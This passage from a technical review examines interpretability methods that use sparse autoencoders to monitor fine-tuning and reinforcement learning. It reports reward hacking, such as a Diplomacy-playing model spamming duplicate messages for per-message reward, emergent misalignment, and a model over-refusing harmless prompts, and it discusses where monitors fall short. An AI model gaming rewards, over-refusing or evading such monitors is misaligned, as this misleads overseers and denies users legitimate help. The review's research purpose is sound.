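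Many of the same features also grew stronger in models fine-tuned on good medical advice, but by less. A stronger "villain" feature therefore isn't enough to show that fine-tuning did harm, and developers need a harmless fine-tuning run on the same subject for comparison. SAEs trained only on pretraining text yielded far fewer relevant features than SAEs also trained on conversations, which is a drawback for anyone using Qwen-Scope's base-model SAEs this way.

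Developers who know what they are looking for may not need an SAE. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured drift along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Each direction came from contrasting system prompts that encourage the trait with ones that discourage it. A regression trained on earlier fine-tuning runs then predicted from this drift how often each checkpoint would give misaligned answers.

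On 468 checkpoints from new datasets, the seven directions missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The best SAE baseline missed 31.8% and wrongly flagged 19.9%. But unlike the SAEs in the public suites, this one had only 256 features, far fewer than the 3,584 or more numbers in an activation. Nghiem and colleagues also used it to encode the average shift, although it had learned to encode activations. Encoding a difference can give a different result from encoding both activations and comparing their features, because the sparsity rule then acts on the difference.

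The comparison is therefore weak evidence against SAEs, but the trait directions worked well. Seven directions for unrelated traits, such as formality and humor, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered. The monitor usually fired at the checkpoint where the misbehavior appeared, not earlier. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated it.

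### Detecting contaminated fine-tuning

*CANARY* addresses a related problem, but it uses "contamination" to mean harmful medical advice mixed into otherwise harmless medical training data, not leaked test questions. CANARY encodes the difference between the two models' activations at the last token of a prompt, removes features that it associates with style, and decodes the rest. The score is the squared length of the result, averaged over 10 to 30 prompts.

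On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score separated contaminated models from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000, even when only 1% of the training data was harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or random tokens didn't raise the score, which suggests that it doesn't respond to fine-tuning alone.

However, the separation barely depended on the amount of harmful data. Cohen's *d* was 3.28 at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%. Under CANARY's formula, the score should rise in proportion to the contamination, and CANARY's published values would imply a *d* of about 0.4 at 1% and 8.5 at 20%. The score may therefore reflect some other difference between the training runs.

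The tests were also easier than the headline result suggests. CANARY's AUC fell to about 0.82 on SmolLM2-1.7B, and to 0.82–0.86 on the Qwen model when the attacker fine-tuned it with a small LoRA. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters. CANARY needs no labeled harmful examples, but it needs the original model and a clean fine-tuned model for reference.

The tests compared CANARY with only one other method for detecting contamination in whole models. That method exaggerates the difference between the two models' next-token scores while generating text, then looks for harmful answers. It gave no signal below 7.5% contamination. The tests compared CANARY with the remaining methods only on a different task, telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. CANARY reached an AUC of 0.96 on that task, the same as a simple comparison of the two models' next-token probabilities. Nobody tried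 that comparison on whole models, so it is unclear whether detecting the contamination requires an SAE.

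## What reinforcement learning changes, read through features

Developers can't tell from a rising score during reinforcement learning (RL) why the score rose. The model may reason better, format its answers in a way the grader accepts, or exploit a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking). Features can help distinguish these causes. Developers also save many checkpoints during an RL run, so researchers can trace when each change happened.

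### One SAE for all checkpoints

If we train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, we can't compare their features directly, because feature 500 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 500 in another. Many features have no counterpart at all, as the experiments with different seeds showed. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) instead fine-tunes one SAE from each checkpoint to the next. But the SAE's features can then move either because the language model has changed or because the SAE has had more training. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* isolates the effect of more training by retraining an SAE on activations from an unchanged model. In one of its tests, retraining alone seems to account for more than 90% of the apparent drift.

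In September 2026, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* introduced Fixed-SAE Track, which avoids this problem. The method pools activations from the starting model and every RL checkpoint, trains one SAE per layer on the pool, and encodes each checkpoint's activations with that SAE, so a feature number refers to the same direction throughout. As with supervised fine-tuning, a feature's drift is the signed average change in its activation, here measured from the starting model to the last checkpoint at the last token of each prompt. For example, a feature that has the value 2 whenever it fires, and goes from firing on 1% of prompts to 4%, has a drift of 0.06.

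The main SAE leaves about 52% of the variance unexplained, so RL may have made changes that the SAE can't show. The team also trained it on the last tokens of prompts but used it to interpret tokens the model generates, where it may fit less well.

### Ten features and a change of format

In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on math problems with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of RL that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer earned the reward only if it gave the correct number inside an answer tag or a box. The team saved 13 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 600, and tracked 12,288 features at layer 27 of 28.

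About ten features accounted for most of the change. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. The team takes this to mean that RL makes a focused edit near the output, but the residual stream adds up the changes from all earlier layers, so drift could grow with depth even if RL had changed every layer equally. The team also lists drifts of 0.1 to 0.8 for individual features without explaining how these fit with a maximum of 0.060, so the relative sizes are more informative than the absolute ones.

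The amplified features fire on paragraph breaks, the starts of new steps, the marks around typeset formulas, and arithmetic operators. The suppressed ones fire on the people, objects and units in a problem and on connecting text. Features that rose along with the reward also mostly marked formatting. About 86% of the amplification happened in the first 50 training steps, although the abstract describes the change as gradual.

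RL amplified similar kinds of features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Across four RL algorithms, the rank correlation between the drifts averaged 0.42. The exact features are less reliable than the general pattern, because the most amplified directions from different types of SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.30.

### Answers that the grader can read

The team graded each answer in three ways. Strict accuracy, which matches the reward, counts answers that give the correct number in the required wrapper. Lenient accuracy requires only the correct number. The tag rate is the share of answers with a valid wrapper, whether or not the number is correct.

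The team then tested whether the amplified features could produce the effect of RL by themselves. They added the features' directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27, at four strengths.

| Model | Tag rate | Lenient accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.092 | 0.275 | 0.050 |
| Steered, strength 5 | 0.317 | 0.250 | 0.075 |
| Steered, strength 10 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.192 |
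| Steered, strength 15 | 0.467 | 0.200 | 0.117 |
| Steered, strength 20 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| After RL | 0.533 | 0.308 | 0.175 |

The published confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 problems. By the strict measure, the model solved 6 of them before RL, 21 after RL and 23 with the best steering. By the lenient measure, it solved 33, 37 and 40.

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate. This product rises from 0.025 before RL to 0.164 afterwards. The change in tag rate alone would have raised it to 0.147, about seven-eighths of the full increase. Most of the early gain therefore came from answers the model could already work out but the grader didn't accept. On one problem, the starting model correctly reached 7 but left out the tag, while the RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and added it.

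The way GRPO assigns credit helps explain why format changes first. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that GRPO strengthens whatever is more common in successful answers than in failed answers to the same prompt. In the starting model's answers, the wrapper was a clearer mark of success than the correct number. All 6 successful answers had both, but of the 114 other answers, 5 had the wrapper and 27 had the correct number.

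According to the abstract, steering recovers "around 80%" of RL's gain, but neither the main text nor the appendix shows how this figure was calculated. In the appendix's results, steering raised strict accuracy by 0.142 and RL raised it by 0.125, so steering recovered about 114% of the gain. The abstract's figure may come from dividing 0.142 by the RL model's final accuracy of 0.175, which gives 81%, but the correct divisor is RL's gain.

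The figure above 100% reflects a difference of two problems, so it doesn't mean steering works better than RL. The team also seems to have chosen the best steering strength using the same problems on which it reports results. At strength 15, steering recovered only about half of the gain. Steering in random directions didn't produce the same peak, so the result depends on the chosen features.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, found a similar split between format and ability. They trained crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained with RL to call software tools. When they replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the base model named a suitable tool in 6.8% of answers, up from zero, but never produced the required call format.

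In the RL model, amplifying one feature raised the share of answers with a correct tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. The RL model's most distinctive features detected the template of a tool call, not the general idea of using a tool. The test cut answers off after 200 tokens, so steering may have helped partly by making the model call a tool sooner.

### Whether the model also reasons better

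Format explains less of the gain when training lasts longer. Fixed-SAE Track restarted training from the point where progress had stalled and ran 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408, and the tag rate rose from 0.108 to 0.983. The low starting tag rate suggests that the baseline is the model before any RL, so these gains would cover all of training. If the test again had 120 problems, the model solved 13 more. This is probably a real improvement in reasoning, but the evidence is modest.

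RL may improve lenient accuracy by making the model more consistent instead of teaching it anything new. The team took 29 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and sampled 64 answers to each from the original model. On average, 23.5% of the answers were correct, and every problem had at least one correct answer.

Examples in the prompt can also replace some of the training. In another evaluation, they raised the starting model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while the RL model reached 61.4% without them. RL may add more on harder problems, or the examples may have been a poor prompt for MATH-500, since they also lowered the RL model's score there to 45.0%.

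The team also looked for features behind the reasoning itself. It selected a small set, called R, that was active in rare correct answers, distinguished hard problems from trivial ones, grew stronger across four mathematics benchmarks, and dominated late in the answers. Removing R from the RL model cut lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by no more than 0.008. Removing R had almost no effect on MMLU or a test of logical deduction, so R seems to matter for arithmetic rather than for reasoning in general.

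This is better evidence than a high activation on worked solutions, which Ma and colleagues showed often reflects surface phrases. It is still too strong to call R necessary, since the model kept about two-thirds of its correct answers on GSM8K without R.

Adding R's directions to the starting model didn't reproduce the effect of RL, and clamping R's features to their best value raised accuracy by only about 0.06, compared with 0.34 from RL. R stays active throughout an answer in the RL model but fades in the starting model. Steering may have fallen short because the features have to be active at the right moments, and constant steering can't control that timing. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* supports this view with nine pairs of models. It distinguishes the mechanisms of reasoning, which steering can trigger in a base model, from the learned decision of when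 to use each one.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* that amplifying features did help base models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematical data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with RL, and used crosscoders to compare the results. Supervised fine-tuning quickly produced many specialized features, while RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

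They then took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and kept the features that were stronger in the RL model on every task. Disabling these features made the RL model worse, and amplifying them improved the base model, even on tasks they hadn't used to find the features.

Some of these features, which Shi and colleagues describe as controlling generalization, may control answer format instead. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1%, about what guessing would give, and the RL version scored 50.5%. The base model may have been able to answer many of the questions but failed to give its answers in a usable form. Scoring both models with strict and lenient format rules would show how much of the gain came from better formatting.

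Their comparison of RL with supervised fine-tuning also needs caution. The crosscoders penalize the lengths of the feature directions, and Minder and colleagues found that this can make shared features look specific to one model. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), the problem persists in crosscoders that reserve features for each model, the type Shportko and colleagues used to find their tool feature.

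### Duplicate messages in a game of Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (February 2026) studied a much messier task than mathematics problems, which have short answers that a program can check. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B with GRPO to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. The training cost about $30,000, and a single game produced around 50,000 tokens of text.

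Yan and colleagues gave the game transcripts to Gemma 3 27B and recorded the features of a Gemma Scope 2 SAE at layer 31. The features therefore came from a reader model, as in the dataset comparisons described earlier, and not from the model in training. The researchers ranked features by how closely their activations in the player's text followed the training step. A language model then labeled the top-ranked features and grouped related ones into "meta-features", such as playing the role of Napoleon.

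One feature showed that the player had started sending duplicate messages. The reward included 0.02 for each message sent while players were moving their units, so 50 messages earned as much as the main reward for capturing one supply center, the type of territory that decides the game. While reading transcripts to investigate, Yan and colleagues noticed that the player was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A second feature tracked the duplicate entries, and text searches confirmed that both kinds of duplicate became more common late in training.

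Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that earn no reward. That is plausible, but the evidence is one run in which two behaviors rose together. RL may instead have made the player more repetitive in general. Training again without the message reward would help settle this, because the diary duplicates should disappear if that reward caused them.

The features could also have given an early warning that another run was failing to improve. The two runs began to differ at step 6 in a feature for the tool that ends a phase of the game, while their rewards separated at step 9. Counting calls to that tool would probably have worked as well, but someone would have had to think of counting them.

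#### Testing the proposed behaviors

To check the proposed behaviors, Yan and colleagues showed language models two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later, first without help and then with a hypothesis such as "ultimatums increase". The hypothesis significantly improved accuracy for 26 of 29 meta-features, 9 of 20 single features, and 3 of 14 hypotheses that a language model had written from summaries of the games.

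The 90% success rate for meta-features is weaker evidence than it looks. For a behavior said to increase, the late excerpt came from text where the feature fired, while the early excerpt was random. A judge who knew the hypothesis that ultimatums increased could pick the excerpt containing one and be right, even if ultimatums were just as common early in training. When both excerpts were random, single features still raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 8 in the original test, which is better evidence that some of the behaviors changed.

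People found the hypotheses more convincing than useful. Three developers of the game environment rated 90% of the hypotheses from summaries as helpful, compared with 85% of the meta-features and 63% of the single features. In a second study, 32 volunteers took the same kind of test as the language models. Their accuracy improved with 7 of 12 meta-features but only 1 of 6 hypotheses from summaries. Some hypotheses lowered their accuracy. Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so the individual results are rough.

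Yan and colleagues also added ten of the behaviors to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a *p*-value of 0.006 from ten games per condition, but their test statistic fits 20 games per condition. With ten, the *p*-value would be about 0.06.

### Splitting a reward into features

Researchers can also use an SAE to interpret the reward instead of the player's text. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for RL from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. Outsiders often can't see that reward model, so IR³ first builds a substitute. It collects answers to the same prompts from the model before and after RL, and trains a network to give the post-RL answer the highest score. In tests where the real reward was known, its rank correlation with the substitute's scores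 was 0.81 to 0.89.

The last layer of this network is linear, so an SAE on the layer before it splits the score into a sum:

$$\hat R = c + \sum_i \omega_i f_i, \qquad \omega_i = w \cdot d_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $w$ holds the weights of the last layer, and $c$ is a constant. Each term $\omega_i f_i$ is the amount feature $i$ adds to an answer's score.

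To find features that reward hacking exploits, Beigi and colleagues need 100 to 500 known examples of it. They compute

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\bar H_i$ is the feature's average contribution on those examples, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution in general. They flag features that add to the score and have an $H_i$ above 2. Suppose a feature for restating the question usually adds 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4, but adds 1.5 on the known examples. Its $H_i$ is 3, so the method flags it. A feature for clear explanations that adds 2.0 points on the examples and 1.9 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an $H_i$ of only 0.2.

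For a model that had learned to write overly long answers, the method flagged 22 features, including ones for restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. The flagged part of the score detected hacked answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as answer length.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained the models with a penalty on the flagged features. In an overly cautious model, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The best existing method left refusals of harmless prompts at 14.5%.

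Much of this lead may come from the known examples, which general methods such as limiting the size of each update don't use. A linear probe trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison. Because IR³ needs examples, it can measure and reduce a known kind of hacking but can't discover a new one, whereas Yan and colleagues found the duplicate messages without knowing what to look for.

### Monitoring a model's own features for reward hacking

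In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) made the most direct attempt to detect reward hacking in open models. They fine-tuned some versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B on ordinary instructions and others on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit how a task is scored. They trained SAEs on the activations of both kinds, compressed the feature values, and fitted a classifier at each layer to distinguish the two. The classifiers' outputs, averaged over tokens and layers, estimate the probability that an answer is a hack.

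The monitor's decisions matched GPT-4o's judgments of the answers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95 on models it had not seen before, whose training data contained 5 to 90% hacking examples. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning but rose towards the end of Qwen's, so stopping a bad answer early would be harder in Qwen.

The models learned to hack from supervised examples rather than by discovering a flaw during RL, so their activations may differ from those of models that learn to hack during RL. The classifiers also learned to identify which fine-tuned version produced an activation, so they may partly detect the dataset's style. Compressing the features before the monitor uses them removes most of their readability, and a linear probe on the raw activations might work as well.

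*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, 2026) shows how easily such a style difference can mislead. Nagilla trained an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B on answers sorted by reward, and a few of its features clearly separated good answers from bad ones. But 99% of the good answers had a boxed result, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Length, a finished reasoning section and a box alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.70, and an ordinary text classifier reached 0.75 to 0.83. An SAE trained without the reward had no features that separated them.

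No one seems to have shown that a model's own SAE features can detect reward hacking as it develops during RL. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) proposes a related method, monitoring unreliable features of the reward model during training, but leaves it for future work. Researchers could test the model's own features by doing several training runs with a known flaw in the reward and others without it. They could then compare how early the features, a linear probe and a language model reading the transcripts each detect the hacking, and how often each raises a false alarm in the runs without the flaw.

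## Correcting training with a diagnosed feature

Supervised fine-tuning does little about rare faults because it shows the model good responses but no faulty ones to avoid. Developers who have found a feature behind a fault can use it to train the model against that fault. This changes the model's weights, so it needs no steering afterwards. Researchers at Alibaba have tried this on endless repetition and on unexpected code-switching, in which a model slips into a language the prompt did not call for.

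### The language feature before a switch

In *SASFT*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied code-switching in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. They tracked a Chinese-language feature's value before the sparsity rule applies. In responses that switched to Chinese, the average value rose over the tokens before the first Chinese one. *Qwen-Scope*, which shares several authors with *SASFT*, repeats this analysis.

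Two experiments suggest that the rise contributes to the switch and is not just a symptom of it. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching less frequent, as described earlier. Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, taking 100 responses without any Chinese and adding the direction at the final layer, on one random token. The models began switching to Chinese, more often at higher strengths, while adding an English feature had little effect.

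These experiments show that the direction makes Chinese tokens more likely. They don't explain why the reading rises, because a change at the final layer acts almost directly on the next-token scores.

To find the features for a language $L$, Deng and colleagues rank them by a monolinguality score,

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L,$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the average activation of feature $s$ on text in that language, and $\gamma_s^L$ is the mean of its averages on the other languages. A feature that averages 12 on Chinese and 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese scores 11.8. One that averages 12 on all four scores 0.

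The top feature depends little on the choice of SAE. Across six Gemma Scope SAEs with different widths and sparsity, the top Chinese features typically had cosine similarities above 0.85, and so did the top Korean ones.

### Penalizing the feature above its usual level

Sparse autoencoder-guided supervised fine-tuning (SASFT), which Deng and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

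$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \max\big(0,\ f_s(x) - \alpha_{s,j}\big)\right].$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the feature's reading on a token, and $\alpha_{s,j}$ is its average reading on text in language $j$, estimated before training. The penalty applies to training text in every language except the one the developer wants to suppress. In the main experiments, the sum runs over the top two language features in each of the last two layers.

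Suppose the Chinese feature's average reading on Arabic text is −2. An Arabic token with a reading of 1.5 adds 3.5 to the penalty, which adds 0.0035 to the loss when $\lambda = 0.001$. A token with a reading of −3 adds nothing.

With a threshold of zero instead, the first token would add only 1.5, and a token with an unusually high reading of −0.5 would add nothing. With 210,000 training examples, Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese in 0.49% of responses when the threshold was zero and in 0.22% when it was the average.

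Many ordinary tokens have readings above the average, so the penalty also acts on tokens that carry little risk of a switch. Deng and colleagues suggest that a separate threshold for each token might work better.

### How much switching SASFT removes

The experiments compared SASFT with two methods that don't use an SAE. One trains the model further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, using a reward for the share of words in the right language. The other, a token penalty, adds to the fine-tuning loss the total probability the model gives to tokens in the unwanted language. The table shows how often the Qwen models switched to Chinese after training on the 210,000 examples, with the percentage changes recalculated from the rates.

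| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Change | Qwen3-8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.81% | | 0.96% | |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.66% | −19% | 0.70% | −27% |
| Fine-tuning with token penalty | 0.53% | −35% | 0.70% | −27% |
| SASFT | 0.22% | −73% | 0.66% | −31% |

Some of the published percentages don't match the rates beside them, and several of the errors make GRPO look worse. For Qwen3-8B, the published reductions from GRPO are 14% for Chinese and 27% for Korean, but the rates imply reductions of 27% and 49%.

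Each rate for Chinese comes from 27,568 responses, eight to each prompt. At those rates, SASFT cut the number of responses with Chinese from about 223 to 61 in the smaller model, far more than chance would explain. In the larger model it left about 182, compared with 193 for each of the other two methods, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. SASFT clearly beats the simpler methods on Qwen3-1.7B, but not at reducing Qwen3-8B's switches to Chinese.

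SASFT cut switching by more than half in 23 of 30 cases across all five models, three languages and two sizes of training set. For Chinese it did so in only 5 of 10. GRPO had a lower switching rate than SASFT in two cases, although Deng and colleagues mark SASFT as the best method in every case.

The token penalty may be weaker because it has little effect on tokens that are already unlikely. If Chinese tokens have a total probability of $p$, the slope of the penalty with respect to their scores is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.1%. SASFT's penalty has the same slope no matter how unlikely the Chinese tokens are, as long as the reading is above its usual level.

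GRPO has a different problem, because it learns only from faults that appear in its own rollouts. With eight rollouts per prompt and a switching rate of 0.81%, only about 6% of groups contain a switch to Chinese.

The Chinese tests used prompts in Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, so they don't show whether SASFT fixes the more familiar problem of Chinese appearing in answers to English prompts. A response counted as a switch to Chinese if it contained even one Chinese character. This method works only for languages with a distinctive script, which is why the other two languages tested for were Russian and Korean.

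It is also unclear whether the method needs an SAE. The difference between the mean activations on Chinese text and on text in other languages would give a direction that fits into the same loss. This is the most important missing baseline, because such directions did so well in the steering comparisons.

SASFT had mixed effects on other abilities. When trained on the 210,000 examples for Chinese, Qwen3-1.7B scored within 2 points of its result with ordinary fine-tuning on every benchmark. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 31.6 to 37.2% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible next sentence, and fell from 55.1 to 52.0% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages.

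Deng and colleagues describe the losses as usually within 1 to 2%, which fits most of their results, but some losses in translation were larger. Suppressing Russian lowered Gemma 2 9B's Flores translation score from 30.5 to 22.9, and suppressing Korean lowered Qwen3-8B's from 26.4 to 21.8. The token penalty lowered the scores by at most 1.5 points in the same two cases. A developer who needs translation should test it separately.

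### Finding a feature for repetition

In endless repetition, a model keeps writing the same passage. To find the features involved, the Qwen team collected responses in which this had happened spontaneously. For each repeated token, they compared feature activations at its first occurrence with those at its last. If a model wrote "so the total is 12" fifty times, for example, they would compare the first "total" with the fiftieth. Features that only detect the word tend to cancel out in this comparison.

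The features with the largest increases rose sharply when the repetition began and stayed high, but remained near zero in a normal response. Selecting features by this increase alone could also pick out ones that respond to position, since the last occurrence always comes later in the text. The team therefore tested the repetition feature by steering Qwen3-8B. Amplifying the feature made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing the feature reduced repetition on prompts that tended to cause it.

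The team rejected a penalty like SASFT's because the same features also fire on harmless repetition. They were highly active when a user asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a request word for word, and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. Good training examples contain only harmless repetition, so a penalty during fine-tuning would have discouraged only behavior that the developers want to keep. Code-switching is easier to penalize selectively because the language of the training example shows whether a Chinese feature should be active.

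### One steered rollout per group

The Qwen team's attempt to steer towards good rollouts failed because the reasoning was imprecise and the text wasn't fluent. They instead used the repetition feature to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, where these flaws don't matter.

The method builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For each prompt, the model generates all but one of its rollouts normally. For the last one, the program adds the repetition feature's direction at every generated token, which should push the model into a loop.

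In both algorithms, a rollout with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The next table shows groups of four rollouts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four normal rollouts, all correct | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
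| Three correct, one steered into a loop | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| One correct, two wrong, one steered into a loop | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Three wrong, one steered into a loop | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first group, with all four answers correct, gives no training signal. Replacing one rollout with a loop gives a strong signal against the loop and also reinforces the three correct answers. On harder prompts, the loop is penalized no more than an ordinary wrong answer, and if every answer is wrong, it isn't penalized at all. A reward that ranks loops below wrong answers would fix this, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't specify the reward.

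### A rollout that the model would hardly produce

The training objective assumes that the model generated its own rollouts, but steering produced this one. For each token, DAPO maximizes

$$\min\Big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\Big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the token's probability under the current model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the model that generated the batch. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between two limits. With the settings in *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), for example, they are 0.8 and 1.28. When the advantage is negative, a token stops affecting training once $\rho$ falls below the lower limit.

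Suppose the token that starts a loop has a probability of 0.9 with steering and 0.001 without. The result depends on which probability is used as $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is 0.9, because the steered model generated the token, then $\rho$ starts at about 0.001. This is far below 0.8, so the token has no effect, even though steering changed its probability the most.

If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is 0.001, then $\rho$ starts at 1, and training lowers the token's probability as if the model had chosen the token unaided. This stops once the probability falls to about 0.0008 and can resume with the next batch. Training therefore treats a rare event as if it were common, which is a bias under the usual theory of these algorithms but is also the reason for adding the rollout.

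*Qwen-Scope* doesn't state which probability the team used. Its algorithm includes no correction for steering, which points to the second version.

The choice may matter less once a loop has started. After several copies of a sentence, even an unsteered model may give the next copy a probability close to 1. Both versions of $\rho$ are then close to 1, and training lowers the probability either way. The steered rollouts may therefore teach the model mainly to leave loops, not to avoid starting them. The team could test this by giving the trained model the beginning of a loop and measuring how often it leaves.

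### Less repetition, with mixed side effects

The team trained three Qwen3 models with and without the steered rollout and measured repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts. Repetition fell quickly to a very low level in all three models with the steered rollout, but only modestly with ordinary reinforcement learning. The next table gives accuracy on MGSM and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

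| Model | Benchmark | Before RL | Ordinary RL | RL with steered rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MGSM | 46.8% | 46.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | 42.3% | 40.1% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MGSM | 70.1% | 71.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 71.0% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MGSM | 76.6% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | IFEval | 72.0% | 72.3% | 71.3% |

The MGSM gains of 5 to 6 points over ordinary RL in the smallest and largest models are probably real. They may come from reduced looping, since a model stuck in a loop never reaches its final answer. If so, the gain should be no larger than the share of MGSM answers that looped before, which would be easy to count. The steered rollouts may also have helped by giving correct answers a positive advantage on easy prompts, where every normal rollout succeeds.

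All three models lost a little accuracy on IFEval compared with their starting points, and ordinary RL caused a similar drop in the smallest model. The losses are still worth examining because some IFEval prompts ask the model to repeat the request before answering. If the losses are concentrated on those prompts, the method has damaged the harmless repetition that the team wanted to protect.

The experiment doesn't show that the bad rollouts have to come from steering with an SAE feature. A program could paste the same sentence into a response 100 times, or reuse loops the model produced on other prompts. A steered loop may look more like the model's own failures, but only a comparison would show whether that matters.

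### Blocking features for misaligned behavior

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied a penalty like SASFT's to emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behavior spreads to unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice and found the features at layer 20 that had changed most. They kept 20 features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. Then they repeated the fine-tuning, starting from the original model, with a penalty on those features.

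For a feature associated with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

$$\max\big(0,\ z_\theta - z_{\text{base}}\big)^2,$$

where $z_\theta$ is the feature's activation in the model during training and $z_{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. A feature at 3 in the original and 5 in the trained model adds 4. The threshold thus varies by token, as Deng and colleagues had suggested for SASFT. Features that misalignment weakens get the reverse penalty.

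Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated prompts from 0 to 40%. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21%. A penalty 100 times stronger lowered it to 2.8%, but also made 12% of answers incoherent. Training only the layers up to the penalized one cut misalignment from 38% to 3% and kept incoherence near its normal level.

The same 20 features also worked when the bad advice was about other subjects, such as law or cars. Averaged over six subjects, one setting cut misalignment by 93%. It also raised incoherence by 2.7 points and reduced how well the model learned the bad advice itself by a relative 4%.

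Deng and colleagues tried SASFT with several choices of language feature, but not with random features as a control. Ustaomeroglu and Qu included that control and found that penalizing random features removed little of the misalignment. Penalizing the features that had changed most removed only part of it, so choosing features by testing them with steering helped. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report that their method balanced safety and learning better than four alternatives, including steering during training and a general penalty for departing from the original model.

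Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the directions of unwanted concepts from the activations during training but not afterwards. A penalty on a feature still lets the model use it if doing so lowers the main loss enough, while ablation makes the direction useless for fitting the training data. Ablation is therefore stricter, but it could also block learning that legitimately needs the direction. Neither method stops the model from representing the same concept along another direction.

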